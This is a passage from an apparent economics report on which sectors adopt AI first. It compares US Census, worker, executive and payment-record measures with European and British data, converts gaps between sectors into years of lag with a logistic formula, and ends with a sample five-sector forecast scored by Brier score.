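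Finance, utilities, telecommunications and electronics were usually near the top, though their order varied. Finance was only in the middle for ERP adoption and was late to move off mainframes. Manufacturing, transport and trade repeatedly changed places. Wholesalers rose once computers could help them track goods between locations, which computers could hardly have done in 1970.

The size of the gaps between sectors explains much of this. Finance was ten points ahead of construction in advanced internet use in 2000, so a few years of unusual investment would not have reversed their order. Several of the middle groups were within two or three points of one another, so ordinary survey error could reorder them.

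When a technology is expensive to adopt, the bottom of the sector ranking is probably the most consistent part. Construction ranked last of the five sectors in 1970, in 1984, for ERP and for advanced internet use. It was far from last in basic internet use, which required little more than a computer and a connection.

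## Measuring which sectors are adopting AI first

Information businesses, which include software makers and publishers, lead in AI use whether the data come from firms, workers or payment records. In the United States, professional services and finance are close behind, while construction, transport, hotels and restaurants are near the bottom. The middle of the ranking is less settled. Health care firms are more likely to use AI than American firms in general, and manufacturers are much less likely to, but both results depend on the measure.

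### The main American survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample has about 1.2 million businesses in six groups. The Bureau contacts one group every two weeks, so it surveys each business every 12 weeks for a year. Replying is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that about 10% of businesses replied from November 2025 to February 2026, when the survey carried extra questions about AI. The Bureau still received about 117,000 responses, but a large sample doesn't correct for bias if firms interested in AI are more likely to reply.

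According to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, the survey selects businesses by tax number, so a company with several numbers may receive several questionnaires. One subsidiary could report using AI while another reports not using it. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the standard errors of the sector rates at 1 to 3 percentage points, so a gap of less than about five points between two sectors could easily be chance.

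The table below combines figures from several sources. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, averaged the last four Census surveys of 2025 and compared them with a survey of workers. We calculated manufacturing's levels from the changes Allen reports. The health care rates are Census figures from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a running record kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. The retail rate is from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the mid-2026 rates are from Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. We estimated the mid-2026 date from that article's rates for small and large firms, which lie between those for spring and early October.

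| Sector | Firms using AI, late 2025 | Later reading for firms | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 43.7%, mid-2026 | 70% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 33% | 37.6%, mid-2026 | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 36.0%, mid-2026 | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | not listed | 58% |
| Health care and social assistance | 20% | 25.3%, late October 2026 | not listed |
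| Wholesale trade | 13% | not listed | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | not listed | 40% |
| Retail trade | not listed | about 14%, spring 2026 | not listed |
| Hotels and restaurants | 8% | not listed | 21% |
| All sectors | 18% | 25.0%, late October 2026 | 41% |

Seven sectors have both a firm rate for late 2025 and a worker rate. The sectors rank in the same order on both, except that finance and professional services swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.96. But the worker rate is about twice the firm rate in information and more than three times the firm rate in wholesale trade and manufacturing. Many AI users in those last two sectors probably have desk jobs at the larger firms, while the small workshops and distributors that make up most of the firms use little AI.

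In November 2025, lagging sectors expected to catch up a little. Goldschlag found that firms in wholesale trade, manufacturing and private education expected their adoption rates to rise by 5 or 6 percentage points in six months, compared with about 3 points in finance and professional services. The expected national rise was about 4 points, but the actual rise by mid-May was 3.3 points, from 17.3% to 20.6%. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) shows that wholesale trade, manufacturing and retail were all still below the national rate that month.

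### 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen compares three estimates of American AI use from the last two months of 2025. The Census survey found that 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, implied that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI.

The executive survey's figure weights each firm by its number of employees. Firms with 250 or more workers are 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the jobs, so the figure mostly describes large firms. Allen thinks most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who is in each sample and whether the unit is a firm or a worker.

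*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an employment-weighted Census rate of 32%, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census rate of 18% and the executive survey's 78%. Most of the rest must come from what the two surveys ask, whom they ask and which firms reply. The executive survey listed seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A factory with a robotic welder and no chatbot could count as an AI user in that survey, but its manager might well answer no to the Census question. When Allen counts only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the executive survey's rate falls to 54%.

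The remaining 22 points are harder to explain. Executives may know more about their firms' AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, since 10 to 11% of Census respondents say they don't know. But even if all of those firms used AI, the unweighted rate would be below 30%. Allen also suggests senior leaders now feel some pressure to say they use AI.

The three rates are poor measures of how much people use AI. In the worker survey, 41% used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow", because in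 most occupations and tasks where generative AI is used, fewer than half of workers use it.

### How the question changed in November 2025

The Census survey switched from counting AI used in production to counting AI used in any business function. This raised the adoption rate in every sector Allen examined, but by very different proportions. The table below uses the levels implied by Allen's changes.

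| Sector | Old question, autumn 2025 | New question, end of 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 47% |
| Finance and insurance | 16.6% | 30% | about 80% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 159% |
| All firms | 9.6% | 18% | about 85% |

Some of each rise was real growth over the two or three months between readings. At the previous year's pace, that growth would have added about one point to the national rate, so the new wording caused most of the increase.

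Much of a law firm's use of AI is in the work it sells, such as drafting contracts, so the old question already covered it. Factories probably use AI more in the office than on the shop floor, so the old question missed more of their use.

Manufacturing's AI adoption rate was about half the national rate on the old question and is about two-thirds of it on the new one. The change of question alone could also have moved manufacturing ahead of other sectors. A sector whose rate rose by only 47%, as it did in professional services, would have needed a rate of 8.3% on the old question to stay ahead of manufacturing on the new one.

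We also can't join the two series by multiplying all the old rates by the national increase. That would put manufacturing at about 9% at the end of 2025 instead of 12%, and professional services at 42% instead of 33%. Growth rates within each series are reliable, so we can say that finance's rate rose 127% in the year to September 2025. Comparisons of a sector's level or rank before and after November 2025 are reliable only where the gaps are very large, as between professional services and manufacturing.

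### "Super Intelligence"

On 19 October 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms whether they "use Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to Executive Order 14434, which the Bureau gives as its reason. The question's examples have also changed since late 2025, from techniques such as machine learning and voice recognition to uses such as pricing, marketing and computer vision for quality control.

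Kent Applied's record covers two surveys with the new wording, enough for a rough test of the wording's effect. Each group of businesses answers every 12 weeks, so we can compare a group's rate with its rate six surveys earlier. If the new wording confused people or put them off, the 12-week rise in the rate should shrink suddenly.

| Two weeks ending | Rise over 12 weeks, all firms | Rise over 12 weeks, health care |
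|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2026 | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 6 September | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 September | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 October | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 18 October, new wording | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 November, new wording | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The national rises with the new wording are within the earlier range and only about a quarter of a point below the earlier average, so the change seems to have had little effect on the national rate. Health care's rises are also within their earlier range, but that range is so wide that this is weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

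The new question may still have raised some sectors' rates and lowered others'. A factory manager who did not think of a camera that spots faulty parts as "machine learning" may recognise it in the new list, which could raise manufacturing's rate without any new adoption. The national series is probably continuous, but until all six groups have answered the new question, by about 10 January 2027, a rise or fall of a few points in one sector is weak evidence that adoption there changed.

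### Europe and Britain

Sectors rank in a similar order in the European Union. According to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, more than 60% of information and communication firms used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 40% of professional and scientific services firms and 34% of electricity and other utility companies. Rates in construction, transport and storage, and hotels and restaurants were generally below 12%. Across all sectors the rate was 20.0%, up from 8.1% in 2023.

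DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025) covers firms with at least ten workers and excludes finance. The data are annual and count the use of any of several technologies, so the 20% is not comparable with the American 18%.

In Europe, information firms were at least five times as likely as construction firms to use AI. This gap is much closer to the one for customer relationship and business intelligence software than to the small one for enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. By this measure, AI is spreading more like software that analyses information than like software that coordinates a factory. Professional services ranked sixth among European sectors in ERP use but now rank second in AI use. Manufacturing ranked second in ERP use, but data.europa.eu lists it among neither the leaders nor the laggards in AI use.

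The leading European sectors also use more kinds of AI at once, such as text analysis together with image generation, while firms in the lowest-ranked sectors typically use only one kind.

Britain's survey has more detail on how deeply firms use AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October, is the second in a series and covers 3,503 telephone interviews from January to April. Interviewers asked firms what percentage of their staff use AI, how often, in which parts of the business and at what cost.

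The survey's sample is too small to rank sectors precisely. If the interviews were spread evenly over twelve sectors, each would have fewer than 300, and a rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The case studies include a mid-sized hotel and a coach company, which shows that some firms adopt AI early even in sectors that rank near the bottom for adoption in Europe.

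### Which work firms use AI for

Among American firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They are least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. Factories and wholesalers do mostly this kind of work, which probably explains much of the lag in those sectors. Marketing agencies, by contrast, sell the kind of work that firms most often use AI for.

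Among firms whose workers use generative AI, the most common use is writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Coding is much more concentrated by sector. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 34% of such firms in the information sector and 24% in professional services use it for coding and debugging.

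The survey gives only a rough idea of how many workers use AI without any decision by their firm. About 23% of firms said their employees used AI for work tasks, compared with 18% that had used it in a business function. But the employee question covers the previous six months and the firm question only two weeks, so a firm where one clerk tried a chatbot in September could answer yes to the first and no to the second in November. This probably explains part of the five-point gap. On the other hand, firms answer for their employees and can't report use they don't know about.

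Firms can also use AI when their workers do not. A dentist's office, for example, might install an automated telephone assistant without the receptionist ever typing a prompt. The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted news site, reports in *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* (2026) that a revised version of the working paper has the same headline figures.

### Health care and manufacturing

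Health care's AI adoption rate was above the national rate in all 26 surveys in Kent Applied's record from November 2025 to the start of November 2026. Its lead in early October, 27.6% against 24.6%, was unusually large. Averaged over 12 weeks, the lead fell from 2.9 points at the start of the period to 1.8 points in July to October, and in the two latest surveys the lead was less than half a point. Health care firms are adopting AI at about the same pace as other firms, from a slightly higher base.

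A sector whose firms lead in AI adoption may still have workers who use AI less than others do. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a March 2026 Census household survey in which people in health care occupations reported less use of AI at work than other employed adults did. A firm-weighted rate counts a doctor with two assistants as much as a hospital with thousands of staff, and the doctor counts as a user even if they only use AI for letters to patients. Adoption also varies widely within the sector, with nursing and residential care homes using AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

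Payment records reverse the order of health care and manufacturing, putting manufacturing ahead. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology* (2026) ranks industries by the share of firms that paid an AI company through Ramp, a firm that handles business spending. In September 2026 the order, from highest to lowest, was information, finance, manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants. According to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 55.9% of the more than 85,000 businesses in the sample paid for AI that month.

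Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and are probably more comfortable with new software than most. The records also miss free tools and AI features inside other software. They may undercount adoption in health care in particular, if clinics get their AI through the systems that hold patients' records. And a manufacturer that pays for a few chatbot accounts counts as an adopter even if little changes in its factory.

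Manufacturing is well below average in AI adoption among firms, about average among workers (40% against 41%), and third of seven sectors in payments. Manufacturers are larger than average, which would normally raise their rate in the Census survey, so their low rate there reflects the kind of work they do. Forecasts for manufacturing or health care should specify the measure used because the results depend on it, while forecasts for information or restaurants would be much the same on any measure.

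### Against the older orders

The closest historical match is advanced internet use in 2000. The comparison covers six sectors: information, finance, professional services, wholesale trade, manufacturing (represented by makers of machinery, electronics and similar goods) and health care. The rank correlation between their advanced internet use in 2000 and their AI use in late 2025 is 0.77. With six sectors, chance alone would produce a correlation that high about one time in twenty. Most of the difference between the two rankings comes from health care, which was last in 2000 and is now fourth. Without it, the correlation is 0.9.

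Health care's rise is the clearest surprise. One guess is that it comes from the amount of writing in health care work, such as notes, referrals and insurance letters, which earlier software could store but not draft. This fits the tasks for which firms most often use generative AI.

Wholesale trade, by contrast, was above average in advanced internet use in 2000, but the share of its firms using AI is well below average. Its workers are still more likely than average to use generative AI. Chatbots do little to help move goods, so the sector's earlier advantage may not have carried over.

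Private education is another newcomer. The NC Department of Commerce lists it among the four leading sectors, along with information, professional services and finance. The Census survey covers only employer businesses in this sector, such as private schools and training companies, so it leaves out the public schools that most American pupils attend.

The gap in ERP adoption between small and large firms in Europe was wider than any gap between sectors, but for AI in the United States, the gap between sectors is wider. Willison's averages of the six surveys up to 4 October 2026 range from 21.1% for firms with 5 to 9 employees to 40.7% for those with 250 or more, roughly a twofold difference. In late 2025, the information sector's rate was more than four times that of hotels and restaurants.

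Unlike an ERP system, a chatbot subscription costs about the same per person whatever the size of the firm. AI is used by 23.3% of firms with one to four employees, slightly more than among firms with 5 to 19. Size still matters within the leading sectors. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI, possibly because large firms do more than subscribe to a chatbot.

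### Who is missing

The Census survey excludes farms, which came last in the 1970 count of computers, and businesses without employees, which include many self-employed translators and taxi drivers.

Sector boundaries also hide some likely heavy users. Allen points out that drug companies count as manufacturers and life-science research firms as professional services, though many people would think of both as health care. Professional services also include lawyers, engineers, advertising agencies and computer services firms, which may account for much of the sector's high adoption rate.

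The largest gap in the Census survey is government. The survey leaves out state and local government, which is among the five largest American sectors by both output and employment. A ranking of sectors based on the Census figures also omits federal agencies, which had the first mainframes.

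## Making and scoring a forecast for AI by sector

Today's ranking of sectors by AI use is the best single guide to their ranking in 2027. The ranking for older business software matches it at the top and bottom but is much less useful in the middle. A simple formula converts the gaps in AI use between sectors into years of lag. At current growth, a sector where 20% of firms use AI is about two years behind one where 40% do. The formula works well for forecasts a year or two ahead, but it can be badly wrong if some sectors will never use AI as widely as others.

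### AI's order against older software

Seven sectors of the European Union have published rates for both ERP and AI.

| Sector | Firms using ERP, 2023 | ERP rank | Firms using AI, 2025 | AI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 60.5% | 1 | over 60% | 1 |
| Manufacturing | 53.6% | 2 | 17.3% | 4 |
| Electricity and gas | 50.3% | 3 | 34% | 3 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 45.4% | 4 | 40% | 2 |
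| Hotels and restaurants | 33% to 40% | 5 or 6 | 12.0% | 5 |
| Transport and storage | 33% to 40% | 5 or 6 | 11.2% | 6 |
| Construction | 33.0% | 7 | 10.8% | 7 |

The AI rates for manufacturing, hotels, transport and construction come from Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*, a vendor's summary of Eurostat data. The rates are almost certainly for 2025, although the summary dates them to 2024. It gives manufacturing a rate of 17.3%, but IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* (2025) puts every sector outside the top two below 16% in 2024.

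The rank correlation across the seven sectors is about 0.85, and a random shuffle would do as well less than one time in fifty. But almost all of the agreement comes from the two ends of the list. The three sectors in between, manufacturing, utilities and professional services, rank in exactly the reverse order for AI. Without hotels and transport, whose ERP rates are known only as a range, the correlation falls to 0.6, and a random shuffle would do as well about one time in six.

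Eurostat also publishes ERP rates for trade, real estate and administrative services. If their AI rates lie between those of hotels and utilities, as data.europa.eu's description of the leaders and laggards suggests, the correlation over all ten sectors is between 0.56 and 0.86, depending on how those three rank on AI.

Even an exact correlation across ten sectors would leave it unclear how well ERP predicts AI adoption. If the correlation were 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9, so ERP could be an excellent predictor or nearly useless. The European AI dataset that DBnomics hosts has 50 activity groups. With 50 separate sectors, the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 0.8, but some of the groups contain others, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

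The forecast based on ERP adoption has its largest error in manufacturing, probably because manufacturers use ERP and AI for different work. ERP suited factories because they had parts lists and stock records to manage. According to Inzonex, European manufacturers that use AI most often use it for marketing and sales (30.4%) and administration (27.1%), where those records help little.

Customer relationship management (CRM) and business intelligence (BI) software look like better predictors than ERP, though the evidence is thin. Information and communication led on both in 2023 and leads in AI, and the two lowest sectors in Eurostat's figures, transport and construction, are also at the bottom for AI. The best evidence on the middle of the CRM ranking is from 2012, when manufacturing ranked above only three other sectors. That is much closer to its AI rank than its second place for ERP is.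 But hotels were well above average on CRM in 2012 and are near the bottom for AI, so switching from ERP to CRM would correct the forecast for manufacturing but get hotels wrong.

Sectors' earlier ranking in AI adoption predicts their later ranking better than any of these. In 2023, 29.4% of European information and communication firms used AI, compared with 18.5% in professional services and 3.2% in construction, according to TechRound. The first two sectors led again in 2024, at 48.7% and just over 30%, and in 2025.

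### Task exposure, existing systems and regulation

Besides the order in which sectors adopted earlier technologies, a forecaster could rank them by how much of their work AI can do, by the digital systems they already have, or by how heavily governments regulate them. No published study seems to have tested all four predictors together against AI adoption by sector, so the comparison has to rely on studies that tested one or two at a time.

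Task exposure estimates the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known estimates, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, cover large language models. Esposito and Zhang summarise them as showing that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. Averaging over the jobs in a sector gives the sector's exposure. This should be a better predictor than ERP for manufacturing, since most factory jobs involve little writing or analysis. But exposure measures what AI could do, so it doesn't predict when sectors will adopt it. It also tends to be higher in the desk-based sectors that led in earlier computing, which makes it hard to tell the two predictors apart with only a handful of sectors.

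Measuring observed use avoids guessing what AI can do. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by the kind of task. In August 2025 computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations and education about 12%, while business and financial tasks had fallen from 6% to 3% in about eight months. These shares are a poor ranking of sectors, because they put education far ahead of finance, which is among the leading sectors in every survey of firms. A few heavy users can outweigh many light ones, the data cover a single product, and a bank's programmer counts under computing. Observed use is therefore a better guide to depth of use than to how many firms in a sector use AI.

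A country's use of existing digital systems predicts its AI use well. Denmark, Belgium and Sweden had the highest ERP use in the European Union in 2023, and IO+ reported that the same three had the highest AI use a year later. Three countries picked at random from the 27 would match about one time in 2,900. Denmark, Belgium and Sweden are all rich and have many skilled workers, which probably explains part of the match. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found a similar link among firms. In a Census Bureau survey of 850,000 American firms, conducted before today's AI chatbots existed, firms that used AI also tended to use cloud computing and robotics.

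So ERP adoption seems to predict AI adoption better across countries than across sectors. One explanation is that a country's ERP rate mostly reflects how well its firms handle new software, whereas a sector's rate also reflects how much stock and assembly its firms have to coordinate.

Firm size matters for any of these comparisons, as it did for ERP. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind larger ones in AI adoption in every European country studied.

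Regulation is the weakest of the four predictors of breadth. Banks and utilities are among the most heavily regulated businesses, yet American finance firms and European utilities are near the front in AI use. Restaurants face fewer rules about their software and are near the bottom. Regulation probably has more influence on how firms use AI than on whether they use it. A bank can let its staff draft letters with a chatbot long before its lawyers allow the chatbot to decide who gets a loan. A survey that records only whether the bank uses AI would not show this difference.

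### When costs are alike but benefits differ

The order in which sectors adopted past technologies may not predict the middle of the ranking for AI because, as Agrawal and colleagues argue, technologies differ in their benefits even where their co-invention costs are similar.

Their evidence from the internet in 2000, when small towns led in email and big cities in ERP, also covers the uses in between. Dealing with other firms online takes expertise, which favours cities, but it also connects firms, which favours remote places. Cities and small places did not differ consistently in adopting it, so the two advantages seem to have cancelled out. Adoption of simple internal web pages, which take little expertise and don't connect firms, showed no consistent difference either.

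Benefits can also differ within a single industry. Agrawal and colleagues cite research showing that insurers that were integrated with their sales agents moved to the internet faster than those that relied on independent agents. An independent agent could take a customer who arrived through the insurer's website and sell them a competitor's policy. Insurers that relied on independent agents therefore had less to gain from moving online, even though both kinds of insurer handled the same sort of records.

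In the hospital example from the first section, doctors and administrators disagree about giving a stress test to a patient with a 50% chance of a heart attack, but agree again at 99%, when both want to skip the test. Better AI software could therefore first delay a hospital's adoption and later speed it up. But a hospital that refuses the software at the 50% stage may never collect the data that would make it more accurate, and could remain at that stage for a long time. A forecaster can't predict this from the order in which sectors adopted earlier technologies, and needs to know who makes decisions in a sector and how accurate the software is.

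The argument is persuasive for particular uses of AI but less useful for forecasting a survey rate that combines all uses. It is mainly a reason to distrust old rankings where the benefits of AI are new, as in drafting medical notes.

### Turning gaps into years

A gap of 20 percentage points means little until we know how fast the sectors are moving. The logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-shaped diffusion curve, lets us convert the gap into time. On this curve a quantity called the logit rises by the same amount, b, every year. For a share p it is

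logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a sector at 20%, with one user for every four non-users, the logit is ln(0.25), or −1.39. For one at 40% it is −0.41. If both sectors are on the same curve and one started later, the time between them is

lag = (logit p1 − logit p2) / b

The American rate at two dates gives b. It was 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census Bureau's survey. The logit rose by 0.44, from −1.56 to −1.12, in about ten and a half months, so b is 0.51 a year. The lag between the two sectors is then 0.98 / 0.51, or about 1.9 years. Esposito and Zhang round the two rates to 17% and 24%, which changes b by only about 0.01.

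As a check, the table below adds figures for other countries from data.europa.eu, Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) for Germany, and Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) for Finland. The figures for the old American question and the three rows for workers come from Esposito and Zhang.

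| Who is using what | Start | End | Rise in logit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms, AI, new question | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, October 2026 | 0.5 |
| American firms, AI, old question | 3.7%, September 2023 | 10%, October 2025 | 0.5 |
| EU firms, AI | 8.1%, 2023 | 20.0%, 2025 | 0.5 |
| German firms, AI | 26%, 2025 | 37%, 2026 | 0.5 |
| Finnish firms, AI | 38%, 2025 | 55%, 2026 | 0.7 |
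| American workers, generative AI | 33%, mid-2024 | 45%, spring 2026 | 0.3 |
| American workers, internet | 16%, 1997 | 42%, 2001 | 0.3 |
| American workers, computers | 25%, 1984 | 37%, 1989 | 0.1 |

Four of the five figures for firms are about 0.5, even though the surveys ask different questions and some leave out firms with fewer than ten workers. Finland is faster, and at its pace the lag between 40% and 20% would be 1.4 years.

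The formula also assumes that the gap between the two sectors, measured in logits, stays the same as they grow. This held in Europe between 2023 and 2025, at least for the sectors at the extremes, information and construction. Their gap in AI use was 2.5 logits in both years, or about five years of growth. Over the same period, the gap widened from 26 percentage points to about 50, while information firms went from nine times as likely as construction firms to use AI to less than six times as likely. The gap between these two sectors was 1.1 logits for ERP in 2023 and 2.3 for both CRM and BI, so the gap for AI is similar to the gaps for CRM and BI.

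### What if some firms never adopt?

The calculation so far assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If the ceiling is a lower share K, the logit becomes ln(p / (K − p)), and b also changes because the same two American rates are now further up the curve.

| Assumed ceiling | b | Lag between 40% and 20% | American rate reaches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | 1.9 years | early 2028 |
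| 80% | 0.55 | 2.0 years | spring 2028 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 2.2 years | mid-2028 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 2.6 years | autumn 2028 |
| 45% | 0.76 | 3.0 years | spring 2029 |

The lag hardly changes unless the ceiling is close to the leading sector's current adoption rate, so two or three years is a reasonable estimate for almost any ceiling the two sectors share.

The formula's answer is much less reliable if sectors have different ceilings. Suppose adoption in a leading sector is at 40% and will level off at 100%, while adoption in a lagging sector is at 20% and will level off at 40%. The formula puts the lagging sector two years behind, but that sector is already halfway to its ceiling, while the leader is only 40% of the way to its own.

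Sectors quite likely have different ceilings on AI adoption. In Finland, 96% of firms in publishing and information services used AI in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland, so their ceiling must be close to 100%. In construction, only a third of European firms used ERP in 2023, three decades after the software became popular with large companies. AI is cheaper and easier to start using, so its ceiling in construction should be higher than that, but nobody knows by how much. The two-year lags between neighbouring sectors are fairly safe to use in a forecast, but the five-year lag between information firms and construction could turn out to be ten years, or construction might never catch up.

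### AI's speed against the computer and the internet

By February 2026, more people had adopted AI than had adopted the personal computer at the same stage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 700 million people use AI each week. The comparison with the internet is less clear because it depends on when we start counting for each technology.

Esposito and Zhang measure adoption from the first usable product, which for AI they take to be GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in February 2019. Seven years later, 45% of American workers used generative AI on the job. The internet reached about the same level in a similar time, and the personal computer took sixteen years. Appel and colleagues find that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI did in its first two years of wide use. Few people outside the field used GPT-2, so counting from its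 release probably makes AI adoption look slower than it was. But many people had used computers for decades before ChatGPT arrived in 2022, an advantage the early internet lacked.

Measured by the yearly rise in the logit, which does not depend on a starting date, generative AI is spreading among American workers about as fast as the internet did between 1997 and 2001, and nearly three times as fast as computers did in the 1980s. At these rates, a group with 20% adoption would have been about nine years behind a group with 40% for computers at work, but is only three or four years behind for generative AI.

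Adoption can also stall before most workers use a technology. The share of American workers using the internet on the job rose quickly to 42% in 2001 and was still 42% two years later. If AI use among workers stalls in the same way, sectors with many desk workers will keep a large lead, and forecasts that extrapolate current growth will be much too high.

### The case that AI breaks the pattern

There are good reasons to think the order in which sectors adopted earlier technologies will mislead forecasters of AI adoption. A mainframe required a room, a staff and a large budget, and ERP required about two years of reorganisation. AI runs on computers and phones that most firms already own, and workers can start using it by typing or talking, without asking anyone. That removes most of the barriers that made small firms and less technical sectors adopt late.

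AI may also do some of its own co-invention. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could speed up its own spread by working out how firms can use it, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. If the plumbing-supply wholesaler from the first section were computerising its invoices today, an AI agent could read the old cards, number the customers and parts, write the billing program and test it against last year's bills. The firm would not need to hire a programmer, and a builder without IT staff could get nearly the same help as a bank. If this became common, skilled staff would give the leading sectors less of an advantage, and the order of sectors could change quickly.

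The wholesaler would still have some of its old problems. An agent can't read the discounts that only the head clerk knows, because they aren't on the cards. Somebody also has to settle disagreements about the rules and take responsibility for a wrong bill. Appel and colleagues found signs of the first problem in how businesses used Claude in August 2025. Complex tasks needed a lot of background information, and the cost of gathering and modernising data may be holding back adoption at some firms. Models have improved a great deal since then, and better ones may need less background, but they still can't use facts that nobody has written down.

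AI reaches workers directly, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems that the order of sectors will change. Spreadsheets reached workers directly too, and the sectors still ended up in the familiar order, mostly because of the jobs people did there. A chatbot that anyone can use should likewise spread first in sectors where most people write and analyse for a living.

So far the figures slightly support the reply. If AI were removing the old advantages, lagging sectors would be gaining on the leaders in logits, but in Europe construction did not gain on information firms between 2023 and 2025. Growth may have picked up a little in 2026. The American logit rose at a yearly rate of 0.43 from November 2025 to mid-May and 0.59 from then to October, but survey error alone could produce much of that difference. Health care's rise since 2000 is better evidence that the order can change.

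A forecaster could name in advance the result that would change their mind. For example, if AI adoption in construction, hotels and transport, measured in logits, gained on adoption in information firms for two years in a row, the claim that AI breaks the pattern would look much stronger.

### A sample forecast for five sectors

The forecast below was made on 5 December 2026 and covers five sectors in the Census Bureau's survey of American firms. It will be scored against each sector's average AI adoption rate over the last six surveys of 2027. Those six surveys together cover the whole sample once, so their average is steadier than the rate from any single survey.

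The forecast starts from each sector's latest reading and adds a yearly rise in logits. That rise is the average of the sector's own rise since late 2025 and the national rise of 0.5. The sector's own rise isn't used alone because each sector's rate has a standard error of 1 to 3 points, so its growth over a few months is mostly noise. Manufacturing has no later reading, so its forecast uses only the national rise.

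Professional services, for instance, stood at 37.6% in mid-2026, a logit of −0.51. Its logit rose by about 0.33 a year, and averaging that with 0.5 gives about 0.42. Over the 1.4 years to late 2027, that adds 0.57, giving a logit of 0.06. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts a logit x back into a share, in this case 52%.

| Sector | Latest reading | Forecast for late 2027 | Range if the yearly rise is 0.3 to 0.7 |
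|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 43.7%, mid-2026 | 60% | 54% to 67% |
| Finance and insurance | 36.0%, mid-2026 | 52% | 46% to 59% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.6%, mid-2026 | 52% | 48% to 61% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25.3%, late October 2026 | 34% | 32% to 41% |
| Manufacturing | 12.2%, late 2025 | 27% | 20% to 35% |

The forecast differs from today's order only in putting finance ahead of professional services, because finance has been closing the gap. The predicted lead is less than a point, so the forecast gives only a 55% probability to finance ranking higher.

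A forecast like this is worth making only if it can beat the simple forecast that today's order will persist, which takes no work and is usually right. Rank correlation is a poor way to compare the two because it gives no credit for knowing which parts of a ranking are uncertain. Scoring pairs of sectors works better. Five sectors make ten pairs, and for each pair the forecaster writes down the probability that the sector now ahead will still be ahead. The score for a pair is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if the sector stayed ahead and 0 if it did not. The average over the ten pairs is the Brier score, and lower is better.

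Suppose the forecaster gives professional services a 45% chance of staying ahead of finance, information a 95% chance of staying ahead of each of those two, and health care a 90% chance of staying ahead of manufacturing. In each of the other six pairs, the forecaster gives the leading sector a 99% chance of staying ahead. The baseline gives the leading sector a 100% chance in all ten pairs.

| Result in late 2027 | Forecaster's score | Baseline's score |
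|---|---|---|
| Finance overtakes, nothing else changes | 0.022 | 0.100 |
| Today's order holds exactly | 0.032 | 0 |

If the 55% is right, the forecaster's expected score is about 0.026 and the baseline's is about 0.055. But the baseline will still score better almost half the time, so a single round shows very little about skill. A fair test needs more sectors, several years or both.

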